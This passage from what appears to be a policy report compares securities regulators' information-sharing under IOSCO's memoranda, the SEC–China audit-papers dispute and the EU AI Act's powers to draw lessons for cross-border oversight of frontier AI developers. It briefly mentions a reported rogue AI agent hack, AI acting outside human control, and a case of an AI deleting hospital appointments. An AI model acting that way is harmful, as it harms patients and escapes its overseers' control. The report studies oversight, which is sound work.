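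Mongolia signed on 18 June 2014, according to *International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)* (2020), a page from its financial regulator, the FRC. This was twelve days before non-signatories lost their committee seats. The date is consistent with IOSCO's pressure having worked, but the regulator had been on the list of committed members and may have been close to qualifying anyway.

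The overall numbers are also inconclusive. Between the 2010 and 2013 resolutions, the number of signatories rose by 32, before any member had lost a post or a vote. It took until the end of 2024 to add another 33. Much of the growth therefore came while IOSCO was relying on deadlines, publicity and technical help. The slower growth after 2013 does not mean that the penalties failed, since the members that had not yet signed were presumably the hardest cases. According to IOSCO, a securities regulator must now sign the MMoU to qualify for full membership, known as Ordinary membership.

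### The enhanced agreement

In the 2010 resolution IOSCO also asked for work on a further standard, to follow the 2013 deadline. Its members adopted five additional powers in 2016, and these became the core of the EMMoU. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation*, a guide for applicants, calls them the ACFIT powers, after their initials:

- **Audit papers.** The regulator must be able to obtain an auditor's working papers and related communications from anyone who has them, including companies and auditors it does not regulate. IOSCO gives the example of an advertising agency whose audit is relevant to a foreign investigation.
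- **Compelled attendance.** It must be able to penalise a witness who fails to appear for an interview. It need not be able to punish silence, because many countries protect people from having to incriminate themselves.
- **Freezing assets.** It must be able to freeze assets for a foreign regulator or, failing that, tell the foreign regulator about the assets and help it to use the local procedure.
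- **Internet records.** It must be able to obtain details of a subscriber's identity, payments and session times from an internet provider.
- **Telephone records.** It must be able to find out who called whom, when, and for how long.

In the hypothetical insider-dealing case, the lawyer's telephone records would not show what he said to his brother-in-law, because the EMMoU does not cover the content of records held by telephone companies. But if the broker recorded its calls, the requesting authority could ask for the recording of the order. The broker's employee could refuse an interview in some MMoU countries, but under the EMMoU would at least have to attend.

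A regulator with no power to freeze assets for a foreign counterpart can still satisfy the freezing requirement by providing information and advice. The telephone and internet requirements cover only existing records, and the EMMoU sets no minimum period for which providers must keep them.

A regulator can join at either of two levels. Appendix A.1 is for regulators with all five powers, and Appendix A.2 is for those that have the powers over audit papers, attendance and assets but cannot obtain telephone and internet records. IOSCO describes the arrangement as a balance between the aspirational and the achievable. The Ontario Securities Commission joined at the higher level, according to its *Notice of IOSCO Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding*.

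Many securities regulators can use powers of this kind only through a court or prosecutor. IOSCO accepts this if the arrangement passes four tests:

- **Speed.** The regulator can still provide assistance in good time.
- **Certainty.** The other body will help without assessing the merits of the request or of the foreign investigation.
- **Confidentiality.** The request, and everything connected with it, remains confidential.
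- **Limited recourse.** People cannot obstruct assistance with repeated challenges in different courts or tribunals.

Certainty is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. A judge deciding whether to release someone's telephone records would normally want to know why the investigator needs them. If the judge can refuse because the foreign case looks weak, the requesting authority cannot rely on getting the records, even though its counterpart has signed the agreement. But the judge's scrutiny also protects the person under investigation, so a country may have good reason to keep it.

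IOSCO puts much less pressure on regulators to sign the EMMoU. Membership is voluntary, there is no list of committed members, and a regulator that stays out keeps all its rights in IOSCO and under the MMoU. When two regulators have signed the EMMoU, they use it for all their requests to each other. If one of them has signed only the MMoU, they use the MMoU instead. A regulator that wants reliable access to foreign telephone records therefore has a practical reason to obtain the additional powers, even without a penalty for lacking them.

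### Counting the links

An example with four countries shows why IOSCO examines domestic law so carefully. Suppose the regulators of countries A, B, C and D sign an agreement without screening. Each can ask the other three for records, which makes twelve one-way links (4 × 3). If D's regulator has no legal power to compel disclosure, the three links for requests to D fail. The other nine still work, so the agreement appears to have kept three-quarters of its value.

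This assumes that useful records are spread evenly across the four countries. If all the useful records are in D, the only links worth using are the three from A, B and C to D, and all three fail. The other nine links work, but they lead to countries with nothing to send. If the regulators are equally likely to want any given record, the share of requests that fail will equal the share of records in countries whose regulators cannot obtain or send them. Adding signatories without relevant records would not help.

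The result is the same if D's regulator can compel records only for its own cases, or can compel them for others but cannot lawfully send them abroad. D could still pass on public information, or anything a broker gave it willingly. This may help some investigations, but a broker who has helped a client break the law is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

Screening would keep D out until its law changed. D would lose the three links through which it asks the others for help, leaving six links among A, B and C, all of which work. Those three would gain no records they could not get before, but they would know which requests are worth sending, and D would have a reason to change its law. Without screening, D could receive help indefinitely without being able to return it.

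Excluding a member closes links in both directions, so a few absences can remove many links. The 97 signatories in 2013 had 9,312 one-way links among them, compared with 15,500 if all 125 members had signed. The 28 non-signatories were just over a fifth of the membership, but their absence removed two-fifths of the possible links. This overstates the practical loss, because some of them could still exchange information under bilateral memoranda.

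Bank and brokerage records are spread across many countries, although financial centres hold a disproportionate share. Frontier developers' records are concentrated in a few countries, so an agreement among AI regulators would be closer to the case in which D has everything. If a leading developer's home country gave its regulator no power to obtain the logs, or no permission to share them, dozens of other signatories could not make up for it.

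### Cooperation before legislation

Some argue that AI regulators have to cooperate through voluntary networks before they acquire legal powers, although the securities example may suggest the reverse order. On this view, officials learn what they need by working together and can then explain to their legislatures which powers they lack. A regulator that has never received a foreign request may struggle to persuade anyone that it needs a law for answering one.

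Some of the history of securities regulation supports this view. The SEC signed cooperation memoranda with Swiss, Japanese and British authorities between 1982 and 1986, before Congress gave it the power in 1988 to compel evidence on their behalf.

IOSCO's list of committed members also gave regulators a way to cooperate before the law was ready. By applying, a regulator learns exactly which domestic laws stand in its way, and IOSCO suggests that it can use this finding to seek legislation. Being on the list may bring some immediate benefit too, because many regulators consider whether a counterpart is willing to cooperate before helping it, and a public commitment is evidence of willingness.

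Members also taught one another how to qualify. In March 2007, signatories and committed members from the Asia-Pacific region met in Kuala Lumpur to compare experience, according to *參加國際證券管理組織（IOSCO）亞太區域委員會（APRC）多邊資訊交換合作備忘錄（MMOU）研討會報告* by 胡 and 羅 (2007), two Taiwanese officials who attended. A French member of the Screening Group explained the legal requirements, and IOSCO's secretariat described the expert help that applicants could request. IOSCO also has a form on which non-signatories give dates for each step towards applying and say whether they need help amending their laws.

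Members that had committed to changing their laws still could not use the MMoU until they had done so. South Korea and Uruguay, for example, first had to close the gaps in their legal powers. Eight years after IOSCO adopted the MMoU, 43 members had yet to fulfill their commitments, and IOSCO eventually resorted to taking away members' votes.

Use of the MMoU grew quickly in this period, to more than 1,600 requests in 2010, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU Ten Years of Enhancing Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*. An official at Malaysia's regulator said that it had helped investigators there obtain bank records and locate witnesses. Such experience may well build trust, but regulators gained it after qualifying to use the MMoU, so it is weak evidence for what a network could achieve before its members had legal powers.

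It is also hard to tell how much the training contributed to the rise from 65 signatories to 97, because IOSCO increased its technical help and its pressure at the same time. Governments may also have had their own reasons to reform, such as attracting foreign investors.

The committed members were also working towards a definite legal standard. They knew the nine questions, outside examiners had told them which ones they failed, and after 2010 they had a deadline for reapplying. Members of a voluntary network without such a standard could stay in useful contact for years without any of them asking a legislature for a new power.

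## Whether the securities agreement changed enforcement and investment

Securities regulators now send one another thousands of requests a year under the MMoU, but they may catch no more offenders than before, and investors may be no safer. Economists have looked for the agreement's effects in enforcement records, trading costs and investment figures. Roger Silvers, an accounting professor at the University of Utah and a former senior economist at the SEC, wrote or co-wrote the main studies.

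### Countries that joined at different times

Cross-border investment grew in almost every year after 2002, so a rise after a country joined is weak evidence that joining caused it. The studies instead use the fact that countries joined at different times. Two regulators could use the MMoU with each other only once both had signed it. Silvers (2021), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, gives the example of Singapore, which joined in 2005. Its regulator could then use the MMoU with Germany's, which had already signed, but not with Switzerland's until the Swiss joined in 2010. If the MMoU encourages investment, German investment in Singapore should have risen in 2005 relative to Swiss investment there, and Swiss investment should have risen in 2010.

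This comparison is fair only if countries did not time their joining to suit the markets. Silvers argues that they had little chance to do so. Governments backed the MMoU after 11 September largely to fight terrorist financing. Becoming a signatory then took 14 months on average, and each country's time depended on obscure secrecy laws and on how busy the examiners were. A regulator that wanted a link with one important country also got links with all the other signatories, including future ones whose joining dates it could not control.

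The argument is plausible, but IOSCO's deadlines also influenced the dates, and a government that wanted foreign investment had a reason to hurry. Silvers can account for changes that made a country more attractive to all investors at once, but less easily for changes that affected only some pairs of countries. He acknowledges that he cannot rule out other causes.

### More cases against foreign companies

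Silvers (2021) attached the enforcement study to *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board. The study covers 1,652 foreign companies listed in the United States between 1995 and 2010, and counts each company once per year. The SEC took action in 52 of 8,292 company-years (0.63 per cent) where the home regulator had not applied to join the MMoU, and in 121 of 6,300 (1.92 per cent) where it had applied.

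Part of this threefold difference comes from a general increase in SEC enforcement, from two actions against these companies in 1995 to 24 in 2005. After Silvers adjusts for differences between countries and years, the odds of an action roughly double once the home regulator applies. An effect that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The increase is less than one action per hundred company-years, so critics who had called SEC enforcement against foreign companies infrequent could still say so.

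The study starts its "after" period when a regulator applies to join the agreement, which is before any records could arrive under it. This may make the measured effect too small. But if enforcement rose as soon as a regulator applied, the cause must have been something other than those records, such as a new domestic law or a greater willingness to help informally.

In a summary of this research, *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, Silvers reports that the SEC's earlier bilateral memoranda had no discernible effect on enforcement. He concludes that a network gives regulators stronger incentives to cooperate than separate bilateral agreements do. His published figures are less clear-cut, because although a single bilateral memorandum had no significant effect, companies from countries with a "secondary" one (apparently a further agreement with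 the same country) faced about three times the odds of an SEC action, an effect as large as the MMoU's in the same test.

Silvers reports that very few countries signed new bilateral memoranda with the SEC during the period, so the bilateral figures mostly compare countries that already had a memorandum with countries that had none. The two groups also differed in many other ways. The evidence that enforcement rose with the MMoU is much stronger than the evidence that the MMoU worked better than the earlier bilateral memoranda.

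### Cheaper trading and more foreign investment

Dealers offer to buy shares at one price and sell them at a higher one. The gap, called the bid-ask spread, is a cost to investors. In the invented insider-dealing case, whoever sold the brother-in-law his shares lost money when the price jumped. Dealers who expect to trade with insiders widen the spread to cover such losses, so a narrower spread suggests that they see less risk of insider dealing.

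Silvers examined about 1.1 million quarterly observations of shares in 59 markets. His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity*, reports that spreads on purely domestic shares narrowed by 7 to 13 per cent after a country joined the agreement. For shares listed outside the company's home country, liquidity improved by a further 18 to 25 per cent once the regulators of both countries had joined. The published version puts the reduction in spreads for these shares at 18 to 35 per cent, depending on the statistical model.

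The investment study uses an annual International Monetary Fund survey of shareholdings between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017. Silvers compares each pair in which both countries had joined the agreement with other pairs that include one of the same two countries. He finds that investment was 11 per cent higher once both had joined. His reported t-statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 19 per cent, and a more traditional method gives 20 per cent. More than three-quarters of the effect appeared in the first year that both countries were members.

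To test whether the method would show an effect even with the wrong dates, Silvers shuffled the joining years among countries 1,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 32 of the shuffled versions gave a larger estimate than the real dates. The link also made no difference where the country receiving the money had capital controls, which are legal limits on foreign investment. This would be expected if the MMoU worked by reassuring investors, since reassurance does not remove those limits.

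Silvers equates the 11 per cent with about $1.8 trillion by applying the percentage to average worldwide cross-border shareholdings. Those shareholdings include investment between countries that had no link, so the dollar figure is only a rough illustration. The 11 per cent is also relative, so if investors moved money from unlinked countries to linked ones, the study would show a gain even though total investment had not changed.

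In the same data, bilateral memoranda have an estimated effect of about 9 per cent, but this estimate is less certain. Silvers gives it less weight because growing investment between two countries may be what leads them to sign a memorandum.

Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, compared companies that had also listed their shares in the United States, which put them under the SEC's oversight, with companies from the same country that had not. After a country signed the MMoU, foreign investment in the US-listed companies rose by $110 billion relative to the others. A 2018 version of the study used data on 1,232 mutual funds from 65 countries, according to Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018). American funds increased their holdings of the US-listed companies by 2 per cent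 and other funds by 7 per cent, so investors outside the United States seem to have benefited most from the SEC's greater reach.

The $110 billion is mostly a shift between companies in the same country. Silvers, who co-wrote that study, says it found no net change in investment between countries, which conflicts with his later figure of 11 per cent. He argues that the earlier study was poorly suited to measuring the net change, a limitation stated in the paper, because it could not control for economic changes that made a whole country more or less attractive. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence for an overall increase in investment comes largely from one study.

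The working paper *Institutional mobility in global capital markets* (Hayes and Silvers, 2023) finds more cross-border mergers between countries whose regulators cooperate. It combines the MMoU with other instruments, including bilateral memoranda and the Hague Conventions, so the result can't be attributed to the MMoU alone. It also finds that cooperation raised the market value of foreign companies listed in the United States, but only for those with substantial assets there. Records from abroad may help the SEC prove a case, but it still needs assets to seize if the company refuses to pay, a difficulty Ofcom also had with 4chan.

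### Separating the agreement from the legal reforms

Silvers acknowledges that countries often changed their laws shortly before signing. If South Korean shares became cheaper to trade after South Korea closed the gaps in its regulator's powers and signed, the reason might be that the regulator could now investigate Korean brokers more effectively, even if it never sent a record abroad.

The 7 to 13 per cent improvement for domestic shares combines the two effects, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary. The additional gain for shares listed abroad is a better but still imperfect guide to the effect of sharing. It compares, for example, a Korean company's shares in New York with American shares there. A Korean reform could make the Korean company safer without affecting the American ones, and this could narrow the spread on its shares even if the two regulators exchanged no records.

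This problem affects the investment study less. A safer Korean market should attract investors from everywhere. Silvers's method removes any change that affected all of Korea's foreign investors equally, leaving the difference between investors whose regulators had joined and those whose regulators had not. Korea also gained new links whenever another country joined, without changing its own law again. Lang and colleagues avoid much of the problem too, because the companies they compare were subject to the same domestic reforms.

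Silvers argues that reform would, if anything, hide the effect of sharing on enforcement, because a stronger home regulator leaves less for the SEC to do. But such a regulator may also find more evidence to pass on. He reports that enforcement rose by similar amounts for early and late joiners. This is slight evidence that reform was not the main cause of the rise, although joining late is only a rough sign of how much a country had to change.

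The studies cannot separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of the legal powers to share information, because IOSCO screens for those powers and the data therefore contain no group of regulators that signed the MMoU without them. These results give no reason to expect a similar effect if AI regulators signed a similar text before their legislatures gave them those powers.

### Other researchers' findings

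Silvers is an author of every study described so far. His enforcement and investment papers and the one with Lang all appeared in peer-reviewed journals. He discussed the enforcement study with IOSCO's enforcement committee and the group that screens applicants. Their comments probably improved his account of how the MMoU works, but these officials had an interest in its success.

Other research has found effects in the same direction. Tsang, Xiang and Yu (2023), in *Cross‐border regulatory enforcement and corporate voluntary disclosure*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States with American companies. They report that the foreign companies published more earnings forecasts, and more accurate ones, after their home countries signed the agreement. The effect was stronger for companies from countries with weaker institutions, where a foreign regulator's new reach would presumably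 matter most.

*Cross-Border Regulatory Enforcement and the Accounting Information Quality of Chinese Firms* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that US-listed Chinese companies manipulated earnings less after China joined the securities agreement in 2007. Because the study covers one country with one joining date, it is harder to rule out other events around that time as causes, such as the financial crisis that followed.

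Chang and He (2025), in *Regulatory Cooperation, Enforcement, and Accounting Restatements of US‐Listed Foreign Firms*, studied the corrections that US-listed foreign companies make to their published accounts. A fall in corrections can mean either that companies are making fewer misstatements or that they are hiding more of them. Chang and He used a statistical method to separate the two. They found that after their home countries joined the agreement, companies made fewer misstatements and admitted to more of those they did make.

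*Cross-Border Regulatory Enforcement and Firms' Asymmetric Cost Behavior* reports that US-listed foreign companies became quicker to cut costs when sales fell, which it treats as a sign of better management.

These four studies extend Silvers's work to new outcomes, so they do not replicate his estimates for enforcement or investment. They all compare foreign companies listed in the United States before and after their home countries joined the agreement. If countries' reasons for joining also affected how their companies behaved, all four could share the same error.

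### What AI regulators could measure

Several of these studies are possible only because investors price the risk of fraud. Dealers widen the spread when they expect insider dealing, and funds avoid companies whose accounts they distrust. But a frontier developer's failures may harm hospital patients who own none of its shares, and its investors might even lose money from better oversight if a regulator delayed a profitable model. Market prices therefore don't measure the benefit to those patients when a regulator becomes able to read a foreign developer's incident logs.

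Enforcement actions and corrected disclosures have counterparts in AI. Regulators could count the penalties they impose on developers, or how often developers correct their published test results. They could also count incident reports, but these are as ambiguous as corrections to company accounts. If developers reported more incidents after regulators began sharing information, the models might have become more dangerous, or the developers might have become less willing to hide incidents.

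The small number of frontier developers would also make an AI agreement's effect on enforcement hard to measure. At the rates Silvers found for the SEC, regulators overseeing ten developers would bring about one case every sixteen years without an agreement and one every five years with it. It would take decades to distinguish those rates statistically. Evaluators would have to follow individual requests instead, recording whether the logs arrived, how long they took and whether the requesting authority made a different decision because of them.

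## China and the audit papers: when a signatory's law blocks disclosure

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) passed IOSCO's screening and signed the MMoU in 2007. In June 2010 the SEC asked the CSRC under the agreement for an auditor's papers on a Chinese solar-panel maker whose shares traded on NASDAQ. The CSRC obtained the papers within seven weeks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014), a decision by one of the SEC's administrative judges. But the SEC's *Corrected Order on the Basis of Offers of Settlement of Certain Respondents* (2015) records that the CSRC did not pass them to the SEC until November 2013.

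### Why the SEC wanted the papers

An auditor's working papers record how it checked a company's accounts, what the managers told it and what it concluded. They can show whether the company lied to its auditor, or whether the auditor helped the company lie.

One of the SEC's investigations concerned a Chinese seafood company listed in New York. It had paid $27 million for a business whose main asset was the know-how for an algae-based drink. Someone had acquired that know-how five months earlier for $8,600. The company gave the SEC documents and some of its executives testified, but investigators also wanted to see whether the auditor had tested the valuation. The auditor, the Beijing firm Dahua, kept its papers in Shenzhen. It consulted China's finance ministry, which, with the CSRC, regulates accountants, and then declined to hand over the papers.

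The SEC had ten such investigations, involving Dahua and the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress strengthened in 2010, requires foreign firms that audit US-listed companies to give the SEC their papers on request. The firms had also registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. When Deloitte and PwC registered in 2004, they withheld their consent to cooperate, citing a law firm's opinion that Chinese law prevented it. The PCAOB registered them anyway and told them that American law still applied, so both sides knew about the conflict years before anyone asked for the papers.

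### State secrets and sovereignty

On 10 October 2011 the CSRC and the finance ministry called in the five firms and a sixth. Officials told them that they could not give papers directly to foreign regulators, that they would face penalties if they did so without authorisation, and that foreign regulators should approach the Chinese authorities instead. PwC understood that individual employees might face punishment too.

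The firms cited China's laws on state secrets and archives, and a 2009 directive that kept audit papers in the country unless the authorities approved their release. China objected that the papers might contain secrets and, on grounds of sovereignty, that a foreign agency should not collect evidence in China by giving orders to Chinese firms. In the KBR case, the UK Supreme Court relied on a principle similar to the sovereignty objection.

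The first objection covered only a small part of the solar company's file. In 2012 the CSRC asked Deloitte to search the file for state secrets, and a team spent about two weeks reading it page by page. Judging by a Deloitte director's testimony, the team's spreadsheet of findings had between 15 and 60 entries. The secrets included "technology know-how" and unpublished government policy. Bank statements, customer confirmations and the auditor's own findings generally contained none.

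The director understood a state secret to be anything whose disclosure would "affect the interest of the state". A frontier developer's incident logs could contain far more technical know-how than a solar company's audit papers, so a government using such a broad definition could withhold most of the logs.

China later put the sovereignty objection into its Securities Law. Article 177 of the revised law, in force since 1 March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also forbids any organisation or individual to give documents about securities business to anyone abroad without the approval of the CSRC and the other government departments concerned. The accounting firms had already needed the same kind of approval during their dispute with the SEC.

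Article 177 allows the CSRC to cooperate with foreign regulators, so it is not an absolute ban. China can argue that the article is consistent with the MMoU because a foreign regulator can still send its request to the CSRC. But the CSRC may need other departments to agree. If it wants to help and another department objects, the requesting authority gets nothing, and it may never learn whether the CSRC or the other department refused.

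### Whether China answered the requests

SEC staff said that asking the CSRC had been fruitless. Deloitte delivered nineteen boxes of papers on the solar company to the CSRC in July 2010, but the CSRC gave the SEC a "variety" of explanations for not passing them on. In June 2011 the SEC asked for Deloitte's papers on a maker of printing equipment, and that request also failed.

Investigators on other cases then stopped asking the CSRC for papers, and in at least six of the ten investigations the SEC never asked at all. The accounting firms stressed this, arguing that the SEC was about to punish them for refusing to use an illegal channel when it had not tried the legal one. PwC told the CSRC in December 2011 that it had assembled between 1,600 and 2,200 pages. KPMG learned only in June 2013 that the SEC had never requested its papers through the CSRC.

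Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner who became its chairman in 2025, testified for the firms. He said the SEC had traditionally resolved such conflicts through agreements with foreign regulators, and he doubted that prosecuting the firms would produce the papers any sooner.

The firms had a fair point about the six untested cases, but the SEC had made its two requests through the channel they recommended. One request was for a solar company's papers. In 2012, after Deloitte had blacked out the secrets in them at the CSRC's office, the CSRC eventually offered to release the papers on two conditions. The SEC replied on 8 May that the conditions were inconsistent with the help it needed, and opened proceedings against Deloitte the next day. The judge removed most of the account of the regulators' dealings from the public version of his decision because he feared it might disturb their talks,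 so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the conditions were reasonable.

Further talks failed, and on 3 December 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against all five firms.

The CSRC then changed its practice. In February 2013 Chinese officials told Deloitte that they had consulted the State Council, China's cabinet, and worked out a procedure. The firm would screen its papers for state secrets and submit them to the CSRC, which would process them further and deal with the foreign regulator. In May the PCAOB signed a memorandum on enforcement with the CSRC and the finance ministry.

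In July 2013 the CSRC sent the SEC papers on Longtop, a financial technology company whose auditor, Deloitte, had resigned after finding signs of fraud. The SEC had asked for the CSRC's help almost a year earlier, according to the National Law Review. Deloitte had spent about 9,000 working hours screening the papers. The SEC had also sued Deloitte in an American court to enforce a subpoena for them. It dropped that case in January 2014. In a notice reproduced by Webb-site, it cited the volume of documents it had received and the CSRC's recent cooperation.

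The law firm Charltons describes these deliveries as assistance under the MMoU. If so, the agreement eventually worked, but three years is a long time in a fraud investigation. Without PwC's papers, for instance, the SEC could not gather enough evidence to bring an accounting case against a vehicle-leasing company, though it did sue the company for market manipulation.

Yu and colleagues found that Chinese companies manipulated their earnings less after 2007. The companies may have expected the SEC to obtain evidence more easily, but for several years the SEC did not get the audit papers it asked for.

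### The 2014 decision and the settlement

The judge, Cameron Elliot, ruled against the firms on 22 January 2014. They had argued that they had no choice. He held that a firm wilfully refuses a request if it knows about the request and chooses not to comply, whatever its reasons. On this reading, Chinese law was no defence, but it could affect the penalty.

Elliot had little sympathy for the firms, which had built profitable American practices knowing that they might have to refuse the SEC. He wrote that their complaints showed "gall". But he accepted that they feared severe punishment in China and had not meant to defraud anyone. SEC staff wanted a permanent bar on auditing US-listed companies. Elliot instead barred the affiliates of the four large networks from practising before the SEC for six months. He only censured Dahua, which had already left the American market.

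The firms' expert had warned that companies would lose their auditors and then their listings, which could cost shareholders $209 billion. Elliot thought this unrealistic because other auditors could replace the firms. Four American firms and one in Hong Kong had audited Chinese companies and given the SEC their papers without raising the issue of state secrets. Whether Chinese secrecy law blocked disclosure seems to have depended partly on where the auditor was.

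The bar never took effect. The four firms appealed, and on 6 February 2015 they settled with the SEC, each paying $500,000. The SEC suspended the case for four years and set out how the firms should respond to new requests. A firm that failed to certify that it had produced the required documents would face an automatic six-month partial bar. If two or more productions were seriously late or incomplete, SEC staff could ask to restart the whole case. The SEC's enforcement director said the settlement recognised "substantial recent progress" in obtaining papers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *SEC Sanctions China Big Four Accounting Firms*.

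The SEC accepted the improved cooperation but kept the power to shut the firms out of the US market if that cooperation stopped. It put pressure on the accounting firms, although Chinese officials controlled the audit papers. The pressure may still have influenced those officials, who told Deloitte in 2012 that they understood its difficulty and wanted to end the deadlock with the SEC.

### Access to inspections as a condition of listing

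The settlement dealt with investigations. The PCAOB also routinely inspects audit firms, checking a selection of their audits even when nobody suspects fraud. The MMoU does not cover this kind of supervision. According to an SEC fact sheet, more than 50 jurisdictions were complying with the PCAOB's requirements on inspections and investigations by August 2022, but mainland China and Hong Kong were not.

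Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed on 18 December 2020. It works in three steps:

- The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms in that jurisdiction.
- The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
- If a company remains on the list for three consecutive years, the SEC must prohibit trading in its shares in the United States.

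Under the Act, a company could lose its listing because of its government's decision, even if no one had shown that the company did anything wrong. That gave companies a strong reason to lobby their government for a different decision. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 Chinese companies faced possible delisting, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*.

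On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and the finance ministry. The Chinese authorities made commitments on four points that had obstructed inspections:

- The PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting them.
- Its inspectors would see complete audit papers, with no redactions. They could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not take copies.
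- It could interview the firms' staff and take testimony from them.
- It could pass what it obtained to the SEC.

The commitment on redactions was a large change from the 2013 procedure, under which the accounting firms removed state secrets before the SEC saw anything.

The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) called the protocol its most detailed agreement with China so far, but only a first step. *China-Based Companies* (2022) quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as saying that the protocol granted complete access "on paper". The CSRC, however, said that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. These descriptions are compatible only if Chinese officials pass on everything the inspectors ask for.

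The PCAOB tested this by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong between September and November 2022. On 15 December it determined that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its 2021 determination. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The determination did not permanently end the dispute. Article 177 still required Chinese approval, and the PCAOB could make a new adverse determination whenever Chinese officials obstructed it. The PCAOB made none in 2023 or 2024, which is encouraging but does not show how much access inspectors have in 2026.

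### What changed China's position

The threat of delisting is the obvious explanation for the 2022 protocol. The PCAOB and China negotiated a memorandum on enforcement in 2013, but nine more years of contact did not produce complete inspections. They reached the protocol twenty months after Congress passed the Act, when about 200 companies risked delisting.

The threat was probably one of several causes. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers were presumably among the most sensitive, so their departure made it easier for China to open the rest. China's economy was also weak in 2022, which may have made foreign capital more valuable to it. The Act may have made China want an agreement, but the two governments still had to negotiate terms both would sign,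 such as the view-only procedure, which let China protect some information without withholding it.

The MMoU did not clearly oblige China to hand over the audit papers that market pressure eventually secured. It does not list audit papers, which became a requirement only with the EMMoU, and it let the CSRC refuse requests on grounds of national interest. China could therefore have answered IOSCO's questions honestly in 2007 and still refused much of what the Americans later wanted.

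But a longer list would not have solved another problem with the solar company's papers. The CSRC had enough power to obtain nineteen boxes from Deloitte for a foreign regulator within weeks. It lacked either the rest of the government's permission to send them or the will to do so, and examiners reading Chinese statutes in 2007 could hardly have predicted which requests would be blocked this way. The change in 2013 does not appear to have needed a new statute either, since officials described it as a procedure agreed within the government.

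AI regulators could not count on the same remedy. The United States could threaten Chinese companies because they wanted access to its capital markets. Few countries have a market that a frontier developer or its government could not do without. A government that regards advanced models as a strategic asset might also accept the loss of a foreign market more readily than China accepted the loss of American listings. In that case, a requesting authority would depend on the home government's willingness to share, even if the home regulator had every power an agreement required.

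## The European Union: powers to compel and permission to share

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from frontier developers and, on certain conditions, to share it with regulators outside the Union. Two of the developers it has questioned, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. A regulator outside the Union that could not get an American company's records from the United States might ask the Commission instead, provided the Commission had the records and could lawfully share them.

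The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it. The amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full amended text.

The Act regulates AI models separately from AI systems, which are products built on models. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until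 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the providers. It gained 38 staff as enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for any additional information needed to assess its compliance. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office can hold informal talks with the provider. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

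The Act imposes further duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The dangers include biological attacks, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, protect them from cyberattack, document serious incidents and report those incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Office therefore receives some of the information a foreign regulator might want without having to request it. Whether the deletion of several thousand hospital appointments would count as a serious incident probably depends on what happened to the patients.

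Article 92 also lets the Commission examine a model directly when documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when the AI Office is investigating systemic risks in the Union. The provider must give access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, and the Commission can also ask for source code. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the detailed rules extended this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the protection of confidential information. A foreign regulator that trusted these evaluations could ask for the results without needing the weights.

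Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or withdraw its model from the market. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, refuses access to its model or gives misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider can defend itself before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

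The Act provides for daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover against providers of certain AI systems, but Article 101 does not let the Commission fine a model provider for each day it fails to answer a request. A model provider with something serious to hide might therefore prefer to pay a single fine, although the Commission could presumably send another request and fine it again.

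The Act expressly covers providers established outside the Union, so the Commission does not face the difficulty that defeated the Serious Fraud Office in the KBR case. Article 54 requires these providers to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they put a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and supply it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can address its demands to the provider, the representative or both.

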